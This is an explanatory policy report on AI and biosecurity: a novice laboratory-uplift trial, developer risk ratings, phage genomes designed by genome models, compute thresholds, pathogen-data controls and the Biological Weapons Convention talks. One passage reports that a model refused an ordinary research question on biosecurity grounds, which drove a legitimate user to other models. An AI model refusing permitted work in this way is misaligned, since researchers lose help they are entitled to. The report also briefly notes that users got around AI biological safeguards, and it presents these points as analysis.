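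Open-weight models limit what either system can achieve. An American or British testing law would not apply to a developer in Beijing that published its model. The EU could order such a model off its market, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. If that gap is typical, holding back a dangerous closed model would give governments about six months before a similar model was free to download. AISI similarly argues that strong safeguards on the leading models give society time to prepare. Six months would be much more useful to a country about to introduce compulsory DNA screening than to one that hadn't started.

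## The 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for novices

Most of AISI's published biology results come from models answering questions or from people writing protocols they never carried out. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had 153 beginners work in a laboratory and recorded how far they got. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

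### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other group's laptops blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines.

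The tasks fell into five categories: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the "core sequence", a stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

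The trial was easier in some ways than a real attempt would be. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy anything, and they did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project.

Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, funded the trial. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and the researchers consulted them on parts of the design but made the final decisions.

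### Nine people finished

The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. That share was far lower than expected.

| Completed the core sequence | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

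(Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting events.)

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant and was too small to support a conclusion in either direction. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that when so few participants finish, one or two people can change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

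The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to finish as the internet group, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI having more than doubled the completion rate or having cut it by three quarters.

Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have meant a completion rate of about 12% instead of 6.6%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

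After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers built a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and even a drop of about a quarter. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%, and a fivefold effect was very unlikely for the AI models and users tested. An analysis chosen afterwards deserves less trust than one fixed beforehand, though this one uses far more of the data.

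The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but among participants who attended at least 35 sessions the gap was wider and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

The AI group had more people than the comparison group reach the step in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

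### Wrong advice in the transcripts

Many people took the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge was the main barrier. The DNA assembly task seemed to support this view. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials, but only 12 produced the right DNA.

In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones. In their last attempt in the lab, 27 members of the AI group used a wrong combination. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong assembly method.

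That leaves 29 people whose plan could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. Participants could choose the pieces entirely on a computer, where a language model ought to be most useful, but the models frequently gave wrong advice.

The 41% may overstate the participants' manual skill. People who chose correctly may have been more careful in general, and the others might have failed at the bench anyway. The reanalysis also doesn't establish that bad advice hid a large benefit from AI. The internet group had to make the same choice without a model, and Hong and colleagues found that it requested the correct materials about as often. Still, the reanalysis undermines the claim that a lack of manual skill was the only obstacle.

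Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the older models handled badly written prompts much worse. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous and covers only one of the three tasks, but it suggests that a repeat of the trial could have a different result even if beginners' laboratory skills were no better than before.

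SecureBio published this analysis itself, so an independent group should check the recoding. Active Site's decision to keep such detailed records makes that possible.

### Beating virologists on paper

OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants from the first day, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on a written troubleshooting test, according to METR (2026). METR is a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and one of its researchers was among the trial's senior authors. It seems odd that participants with access to such a model did no better at the core sequence than those with a search engine.

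Part of the explanation is that the experts in AISI's troubleshooting test averaged 44%, so a model could beat them and still get half the answers wrong. A beginner might spend a week acting on an error that an expert would probably notice.

Test questions also differ from the ones a beginner asks in the laboratory. The specialist who writes a test question has already picked out the relevant details and described them in the proper terms. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, guess what might be relevant and put it into words. The participants averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, which might have spared them some of the description. Those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. AISI reported the opposite pattern in its own studies.

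Some techniques are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet users became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Newer models still show some of this gap. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five recent models the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 40% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge, but novices, unlike experienced biologists, usually can't supply that hint. The test is small, comes from a company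 with a product to develop, and marks models against what one laboratory decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because written tests built around figures chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

So the written scores and the laboratory result can both be accurate. The computer-based study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in which AI made novices far more accurate, is consistent with this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The worry is that much of the work that looks physical may really be digital, as the DNA assembly task turned out to be.

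### What developers decided

Developers had to judge their models' risks before the trial had results. On 17 July 2025, three weeks after the trial began, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as "High" in biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model is High if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said in the system card, the safety report published with the model, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was applying the rating as a precaution.

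The rating committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards, including filtering biology answers and monitoring accounts. Anthropic had made a similar choice two months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having established that the model needed them. Both companies acted on written tests, expert judgement and smaller studies.

By 2026 Anthropic was assessing two dangers separately in its system cards. For known weapons, the main concern was that AI could let people with fairly basic training do what only specialists could do before. For novel weapons, the concern was that AI could help a capable team produce something worse than anything that exists. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the threshold for novel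 weapons.

Participants in the Active Site trial were beginners following a well-understood kind of workflow, so the results are relevant to known weapons but provide almost no evidence about how much AI would help an expert team.

Developers still have no common test for deciding when a model has crossed a threshold. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) find that the large companies all tie release decisions to thresholds but define and measure them differently. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In a study for Amazon, they asked people with a little scientific training to write attack plans with and without a model, and had specialists grade the plans without knowing who had used one. The model sometimes gave expert-quality instructions in every domain, but the researchers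 confirmed a material benefit only for radiological weapons.

Amazon's study involved no laboratory work, and neither did a smaller one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The AI company Reflection gave 20 novices five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical biological project. Half used its own model, Beam, and half used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. The Kimi group's average score was 6.6 and the Beam group's was 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, so both averages depend on the scores of just three people. When nearly everyone fails, it is hard to tell whether one group did better, a problem Active Site had also met a year earlier.

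### Two ways to read the trial

A sceptic can point out that almost nobody finished, even though the participants had an equipped laboratory, free materials, unfiltered models and 156 hours to use them. The AI group did no better on the measure that the researchers had chosen in advance. Specialists had expected AI to more than double the completion rate, and their mistake is a reason to distrust similar expert judgement when it supports a safety rating.

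Precaution can also hinder legitimate research. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) tested several models on a research question about a technique for preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Every other model answered, and a molecular biologist gave the highest marks to two Chinese open-weight models. The test had only one question and one marker, but if the result is typical, the safeguards are sending legitimate researchers to models with weaker safeguards.

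Someone inclined to precaution would first point out the trial's low power. It would probably have missed a doubling, so it can't rule one out, and its more sensitive analysis leans towards a benefit from AI. Five people with no AI and hardly any experience completed the core sequence in eight weeks, which suggests that the barrier for a determined amateur is lower than the failure rate implies. A real attacker might also have a biology degree, a colleague or a year to spare. Developers had already released better models by the time the results came out.

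The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't greatly increase what beginners could do in a laboratory. It can't settle whether they helped a little, and it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. OpenAI's decision in July 2025 was reasonable given what was known then, because a temporary restriction is easier to undo than an outbreak. But a precautionary rating can become permanent by default. OpenAI and Anthropic should say in advance what laboratory result would lead them to relax their safeguards. Otherwise, sceptics will have good reason to think that no result could persuade the companies to do so.

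### What a trial with 2026 models would need

A repeat of the same size would probably be too small. If 6.6% of the internet group finished again, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, by the standard formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than four times as many as Active Site had. A trial could use fewer people if its main measure, from the start, were how far participants got through the steps, because nearly everyone would contribute some information.

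The researchers would also need to record whether the model's advice was correct and whether the participant followed it. Otherwise they would again have to work out from notebooks whether the advice or the participant's lab work was at fault. Participants in 2025 had only four hours of training in using the models, and better training would help show what the models can do for a motivated user. A second set of participants with some laboratory experience would be closer to the people described in the developers' thresholds. The 2025 trial switched the models' filters off, so a further group using the public versions would show how much of the models' help the safeguards remove.

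METR says the main obstacle to such trials is finding people who can run them, more than finding money. The 2025 trial took four people's full attention for over a year. A second trial should be quicker to organise.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that a fivefold benefit in a future repeat of the trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their record on the first trial is a reason to treat that estimate cautiously, but the estimate gives some idea of how large an effect would alarm them.

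No laboratory trial of comparable size using 2026 models appears to have been published, but one seems to be under way. MATS's *Active Site*, a page recruiting research fellows, mentions a "new 2026 novice uplift study" that should produce chat logs, weekly notebook entries and surveys. Reflection also says its laboratory trials for more capable models have begun and are at an early stage.

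## AI models trained on biological data

Participants in the Active Site trial used general-purpose models, which produce written explanations of biology. Biological AI models mostly take in and produce sequences. A genome model is trained to continue a stretch of DNA, much as a chatbot is trained to continue a piece of text. Other biological models predict a protein's shape or generate candidate proteins for a given function.

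Governments have largely missed these models because they designed each of their measures for something else. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI test models under agreements with the large companies that make chatbots. University groups and non-profit institutes build many of the biological models, often with far less computing power, and commonly let anyone download them. The June 2026 executive order applies to models selected for their cyber skills. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a model that only handles DNA probably doesn't qualify as one. AISI published research on biological models in October, but that gives it no authority over their release.

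DNA screening doesn't fill the gap either. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the November policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but "not necessarily" on developers of design tools. The first outside check on a design is therefore usually the screening of a DNA order, after the model has produced the design.

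### Sixteen working viruses

On 6 August 2026 *Science* published *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues from Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute. The researchers used AI models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people, and some of the genomes worked. They call it the first generative design of complete phage genomes.

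The researchers used two genome models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, with ΦX174, a well-studied natural phage, as the template. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that they built 285 of the designs and that 16 produced viable phages. Some of the 16 killed bacteria better than ΦX174 did in direct competition. A mixture of them also overcame resistance in three strains of *E. coli* that ΦX174 could no longer infect, so the researchers hope such phages might one day treat drug-resistant infections.

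Biologists had built viruses from synthetic DNA before, as the horsepox group did in 2018, but they followed natural genomes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, Juli Peretó, a biochemist at the University of Valencia, describes the older approach as "plagiarising" nature. The Evo models produced combinations that nobody had found in nature. King and colleagues confirmed by electron microscopy that one of the new phages packages its DNA with a protein from a distant evolutionary relative.

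The study doesn't support the more alarming coverage. Kovac (2026) writes in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that the technique "may pose immense danger to human health", but the researchers made nothing that infects humans. IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* is more careful and notes that the results don't show that AI can create a human pathogen, that the phages would work in patients, or that current screening would miss dangerous AI-designed DNA.

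ΦX174 is also an unusually easy subject. Biologists have studied it for decades, and its genome has about 5,400 nucleotides, compared with roughly 185,000 for smallpox. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Patrick Cai of the University of Manchester calls the study an important milestone but notes that phage genomes are relatively small. Even so, 269 of the 285 designs failed in an expert laboratory.

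The models' developers also deliberately left viruses that infect people out of the training data, so the study can't show how well a model trained on such viruses would perform. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University argued in an accompanying commentary that the advance already justifies legally required screening of DNA orders and new oversight, possibly from NIH and the World Health Organization.

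### The threshold of 10²³ operations

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, how they protected it, and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. The requirement lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal rule has replaced it.

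The lower threshold allowed for the smaller size of biological models but didn't separate the interesting ones from the rest. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used in training as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of units of training data. Evo 1 has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion nucleotides. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides.

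| Model or threshold | Computing operations |
|---|---|
| Evo 1 (estimate) | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ |
| Evo 2, largest version (estimate) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk for general-purpose models | 10²⁵ |
| Order 14110, all other models | 10²⁶ |

A model with a narrow task can become very good at it without much computing power. Evo 1, one of the two models used to produce the phage genomes, used about an eighth of the 10²³ operations that would have triggered a report. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, also used far less than that threshold.

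Computing power also doesn't measure what a model learned. Two models of the same size, trained with the same number of operations, would present quite different risks if one learned from phages and the other from human viruses. The order took some account of data, since its lower threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences. But this wording could leave out a model trained largely on protein structures or laboratory measurements.

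The order also placed its reporting duty on companies, so a university group probably would not have had to report anything. The threshold was a poor test of biological danger from the beginning, but it was a reasonable way to find the largest projects. Its main advantage was that a developer could calculate before training whether a model would exceed it, without anyone having to judge how dangerous the finished model might be. Biden's order also allowed the Commerce Department to set better criteria later.

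### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The White House instead restricted funding for laboratory work and placed few restrictions on the models themselves. The United States Government (2026) issued its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research on 20 July 2026, under the same May 2025 order that called for a new DNA screening framework. The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. The list includes making an agent spread more easily, changing which hosts it infects and recreating an extinct one. A new independent body must review borderline proposals.

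Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or individual that the government considers a security risk. Such research includes building models and software and using them to design new biological agents. The restrictions on gain-of-function research apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent resulting from the computational work.

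A university group with federal funding would be allowed to repeat the design work in the phage study. It would probably be allowed to make the phages too. The policy's definition of a biological agent is broad enough to cover a virus that harms bacteria, but a phage that attacks laboratory *E. coli* is unlikely to have serious consequences for society. If the group worked on a dangerous human virus instead, it could still use federal money for the computational work, but the rules on gain-of-function research could apply as soon as it planned to make the virus it had designed.

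The group still has some paperwork to complete despite the exemption. The policy counts bioinformatics, the computational study of biological data, as life sciences research. Every scientist applying for federal life sciences funding must state in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, so the requirement presumably applies to computational biologists as well as virologists.

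There is a good case for the exemption. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it has any practical use. A ban on designing biological agents by computer could also restrict much ordinary drug and vaccine research. The phage work had been public as a preprint since September 2025 (Science News, *AI generated its first working genome*), so officials had time to consider it before they wrote the policy.

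The exemption fits poorly with the policy's definition of serious consequences for society, which includes an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that could help someone cause harm. A published model or design might be such a hazard, and a scientist elsewhere could use it without asking an American funding agency. The exception for entities of concern has a similar problem because it depends on who takes part in the research. A group could lose its funding for working with a listed institution but still release a model that the institution could download.

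The policy leaves the wider question to OSTP, which is to bring together officials from several agencies to follow developments in AI and biology, including purely computational research. The policy sets no deadline, names no members of the group and requires no reports. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group as an oversight body that will review how scientists use the technology. This overstates the group's role, because the policy gives it no power to review or stop projects.

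The independent review body for laboratory research is much better defined. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to set it up. It must have a charter, disclose its members' names and report publicly every year, and it may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work isn't gain-of-function research.

As of early December 2026, OSTP does not appear to have announced any meetings or findings of the AI group. The group may still be active, since officials often meet without telling the public. But scientists who build biological models have no published criteria to follow and don't know whom to approach with a concern.

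The laboratory rules are also unfinished. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance in one passage (until 17 November 2026) and 180 days in another (until 16 January 2027). Agencies do not seem to have issued any guidance by the earlier date. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, an undated web page, says that research identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function work remains paused until the agency sets its own requirements. For now, scientists can use federal money to design an agent by computer, but they may have to wait for permission to make it.

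### Leaving pathogen data out of training

Some biosecurity researchers would start by excluding data on dangerous human viruses from training, which should make a model worse at designing them. Developers can do this without waiting for a law, as the Evo team did, and the model remains useful for most biology.

How much protection this gives is uncertain. Inglesby and Hanke call the Evo team's decision "commendable", but say that further training on pathogen data can partly circumvent it. Kovac quotes them as saying that whether this would be easy, and how much of the missing ability it would restore, are "open questions". The UK institute's October study of data filtering is useful because a government that wants to require filtering needs to know how long the protection lasts.

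Governments can't withdraw the pathogen genomes already in public databases. They have more control over data that scientists haven't collected yet, particularly laboratory measurements that link changes in a pathogen's genome to changes in how it behaves. A model could learn much more about function from these measurements than from another thousand raw genomes. The measurements are expensive and public agencies pay for many of them, so a funding agency could decide before an experiment begins whether the results should be public.

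Vaccine researchers have the most serious objection to removing pathogen data from models. They need models that work on human viruses, for instance to predict how a virus will change or to design a vaccine against several strains. A rule that removed the data from every model would affect them most, because they would obey it. Infectious disease experts have made a similar argument about the July policy, fearing that its limits on laboratory work could weaken preparedness for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

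People who defend against biological attacks need the data too. In September the Department of Homeland Security offered up to $999,990 in prizes for algorithms that detect biological threats in genetic data from the environment, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence*. An algorithm can hardly learn to recognise a threat without examples, and the same is true of software that screens DNA orders by function.

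These objections are persuasive against a complete ban on training with pathogen data. They are weaker against leaving the data out of models that anyone can download while letting vaccine and biodefence groups train their own models on it. Probably few enough groups need the most sensitive data that a funding agency could check each of them.

### Controlled access

Controlled access could apply to data, models or both. To use restricted data, a group would apply, show who it was and what it planned to do, and then work with the data on a secure system. A developer could keep a model on its own servers and give approved scientists accounts, much as companies do with chatbots. It could then see how people used the model and withdraw access, which it could not do if they had downloaded it.

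Many biologists would dislike this because open release lets other scientists check a model's claims, fix its errors and adapt it to problems the developer never considered. A small laboratory in a poor country can use a downloaded model on the same terms as Stanford, but a committee that approves access may trust Stanford more. If a developer runs out of money and turns off its servers, nobody can repeat the work that depended on them.

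Some biological data is already restricted, however. NIH has for many years required scientists to apply for access to detailed human genetic data, to protect the privacy of the people who provided it. This adds work, but research in human genetics has continued. A system for pathogen data could use the same procedure for a small share of biological data, with free access for approved scientists and a deadline for each decision.

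Meanwhile, public investment is going mostly into making biological data open. On 7 October 2026 the research organisation Biohub, two federal agencies and several AI companies announced $1.8 billion in money, data and computing to support open biological data, according to Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026). In its announcement, NIH (2026) refers to "Super Intelligence" models because a presidential order in September told federal agencies to use that term for AI. A Senate bill, S. 4069, would similarly have NIST prepare standards for making biological data ready for AI.

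The October project concerns how human cells respond to disease and treatment, so it doesn't conflict with controls on pathogen data. It could make those controls easier to accept, because a government that funds a great deal of open data can more credibly deny being hostile to open science. The partners are also agreeing on common data formats, and a label for sensitive records would take little work to add at that stage.

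Speed matters more to vaccine researchers. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and a committee that met once a month would have seriously delayed that work. The July policy's procedure for urgent laboratory proposals allows up to 30 days, which would still be too slow for a new outbreak. Established vaccine groups would need to be approved for access in advance so that they could use new data as soon as it arrived.

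Controls also fail sometimes, and the people who get around them may be ordinary researchers. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that users had circumvented its models' biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. The company described the users as "working scientists" and did not claim that they intended harm. Those were general-purpose models, but strict controls on biological models would probably also tempt legitimate users to get around them, particularly if the controls seemed slow or arbitrary.

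### Rating the tools

One way to decide which models need access controls is to rate each model's risk by what it can do instead of how much computing went into it. Evaluators might consider whether it helps with a harmful task, how much skill a user needs, whether anyone can download it and whether the developer has added safeguards. A program that predicts how well a crop survives drought would get a low rating, even if it were much larger than some models with high ratings.

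Funders could use ratings without new legislation. An agency might let scientists release low-rated tools freely but ask for a review before they release high-rated ones. Journals could do the same with papers. This would use reviewers' time better than examining every model above a certain size, and most academic developers would never need a review.

The ratings would be hard to get right. Evaluators would have to rely on harmless substitutes and expert judgement, as they do with chatbots. A tool's rating could also change if someone retrained the tool or combined it with another. Many academic groups have no money for such an assessment and would either skip it or rate their own work, which would have the same weakness as self-attestation in DNA screening.

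A public ranking would also show people which tools are most dangerous, just as naming the models in AISI's biology results would. A government could publish its method and the broad categories, then send the individual ratings to developers and funders. Outside scientists would still need a way to challenge a rating, perhaps through a panel with access to the tests, because they would quickly stop supporting the system if a colleague's model were restricted without explanation. OSTP's interagency group could set up this system, although its only task under the July policy is to monitor the field.

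## Coordination between governments

National screening rules apply only within each country's borders. If a British provider refuses an order because the customer can't explain what it is for, and tells the Metropolitan Police, the customer can still try a company in another country. That company may have no duty to ask the same questions and no way of knowing that the British provider already asked them. Mehta and Hopkins call this "venue shopping" and write that the IGSC standardised its members' screening partly to reduce it.

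Countries could narrow the gap by requiring similar minimum screening and telling one another about refused orders. They have made some progress towards common requirements but have hardly begun to share information about refused orders. American suppliers report concerns to the FBI, British suppliers report them to the police, and European suppliers would report them to a national contact point. There appears to be no public arrangement for these bodies to share reports about DNA orders with one another.

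### A treaty without inspectors

Governments have one nearly universal agreement on biological weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Under Article IV, each member must take the national measures needed to prevent such activity on its territory. Under Article X, members commit to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

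Members have never agreed that DNA screening is one of the measures Article IV calls for, though a government could reasonably treat it as one. A country can therefore claim to comply whether or not it requires screening.

The Convention also has no inspectors, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Inspection is harder in biology because the same equipment can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and a state can regrow an agent from a tiny sample instead of keeping a stockpile that inspectors could count. Members are supposed to exchange annual declarations about their laboratories and vaccine plants, but nobody audits the declarations. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Russia did this in 2022 with allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its request for an investigation.

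The *Hindustan Times* article "Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable" uses the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk as an example of what can happen without inspections. The Soviet Union had been a member of the Biological Weapons Convention for four years when the outbreak killed dozens of people in the city. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations formed a line running downwind from a military plant.

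Negotiators spent several years on a protocol that would have added legally binding checks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks ended. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Convention's meetings since 2006, nevertheless thinks critics underrate the treaty. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and gives the Convention much of the credit. That is plausible, though states may also have avoided these weapons because they are hard to control. His argument also concerns states, and individuals who order DNA from companies pose a different problem.

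### Five working days left

Members tried again in December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to improve the Convention "in all its aspects" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The group had seven topics, including verification, advances in science, and assistance to countries that suffer an attack.

According to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a commentary published by The Trench and written by a veteran of the Geneva meetings, the 2025 draft would create another open-ended group to develop verification measures, some of which might be legally binding. The existing group hasn't been negotiating an inspection system. The draft would also set up two permanent bodies, one to help members with peaceful biology and one to advise them on science and technology.

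The science body is the most relevant to AI. Under the draft terms negotiators settled in August 2026, it would report to members every year, with a compilation for the review conference every five years. In *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson urges members to make AI and the life sciences the body's first subject. She notes that AI models change in weeks while diplomatic cycles take years, and fears members could create the body and then spend another year deciding what it should study.

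The group works by consensus, so any member can block the result. It was supposed to finish in December 2025 but didn't. That month's annual meeting of all members was scheduled for three days but closed after one because Russia objected to the agenda, as it had in the two previous years. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported Russia.

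Members gave the group three more weeks in 2026. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes "modest progress" in the first, in February. The second, in August, began badly because several delegations refused to confirm, in the formal session, the many paragraphs agreed in informal talks. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, sent the delegates home early and told them to consider whether they wanted to be serious.

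By the end of the week, delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, either formally or informally. But each paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole report, and the remaining 6.5% contains the hardest questions. Delegations still disagree about whether the new bodies must work by consensus, what powers the annual meeting should have, and how to treat sanctions and export controls. Importing countries want a way to challenge a refused export licence, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves. That dispute is decades old, and it would probably come up again in any treaty on DNA orders, since a seller that refuses an order from abroad is also denying someone a biological material.

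According to CBW Events, Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. The United States also held up progress in August. It questioned references to legally binding verification, opposed letting anyone but member states pay into an assistance fund, and was the only delegation to reject a compromise on how to select scientific experts.

The United States also wanted to delete a sentence about the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists. Researchers at Tianjin University developed the guidelines with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an international network of science academies. China had earlier wanted members to "endorse" them and said it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". If the two governments can't agree on how to mention a voluntary code, they are probably far from agreeing on a binding rule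 for DNA providers.

The working group holds its final session from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Meyer wants the 2027 conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, since members might otherwise have to wait until the next conference in 2032.

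Even complete success in December would have little effect on DNA orders in the short run. The draft would give members an annual forum on DNA synthesis and AI, which they now lack. A government could propose a common screening standard there, but the standard would need the consent of every other member.

### President Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". This was a surprise because the United States had opposed or avoided verification talks for more than two decades.

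He gave no details, and the White House published no plan. American officials offered somewhat more detail on 15 December, at an event in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help governments with their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and improve the screening of DNA orders. The Trench reports that DiNanno mentioned verification only in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI, and that the speakers sidestepped questions about how anyone could check that such a system worked.

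One sensible idea is to use software to compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers and equipment purchases, which it could do much faster than the Convention's very small staff can. But the software could analyse only the data it received, and a government running a secret programme would leave out the important part. Members would also have to trust whoever built the system, trained it and chose its data. An accusation of cheating against Russia based on an American model's output would probably persuade few people who didn't already believe it.

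Fluegel (2025) is more hopeful in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, and advises members to stop analysing the details of the proposal and use the political opening. He has a point, because an American president had just publicly endorsed verification and other governments could hold his diplomats to it.

Events so far fit The Trench's scepticism better. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea in December 2025. Guthrie's daily reports on the August 2026 session cover the verification talks in some detail and record the American questions about the words "legally binding", but they don't mention the proposal.

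### The AI summits and the network of institutes

Governments have held a separate series of summits on AI, and biology was prominent in the first two. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that they were especially concerned about AI risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Six months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more specific statement, recognising that a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They planned to work out shared thresholds for such risks before the next summit. China didn't sign the statement.

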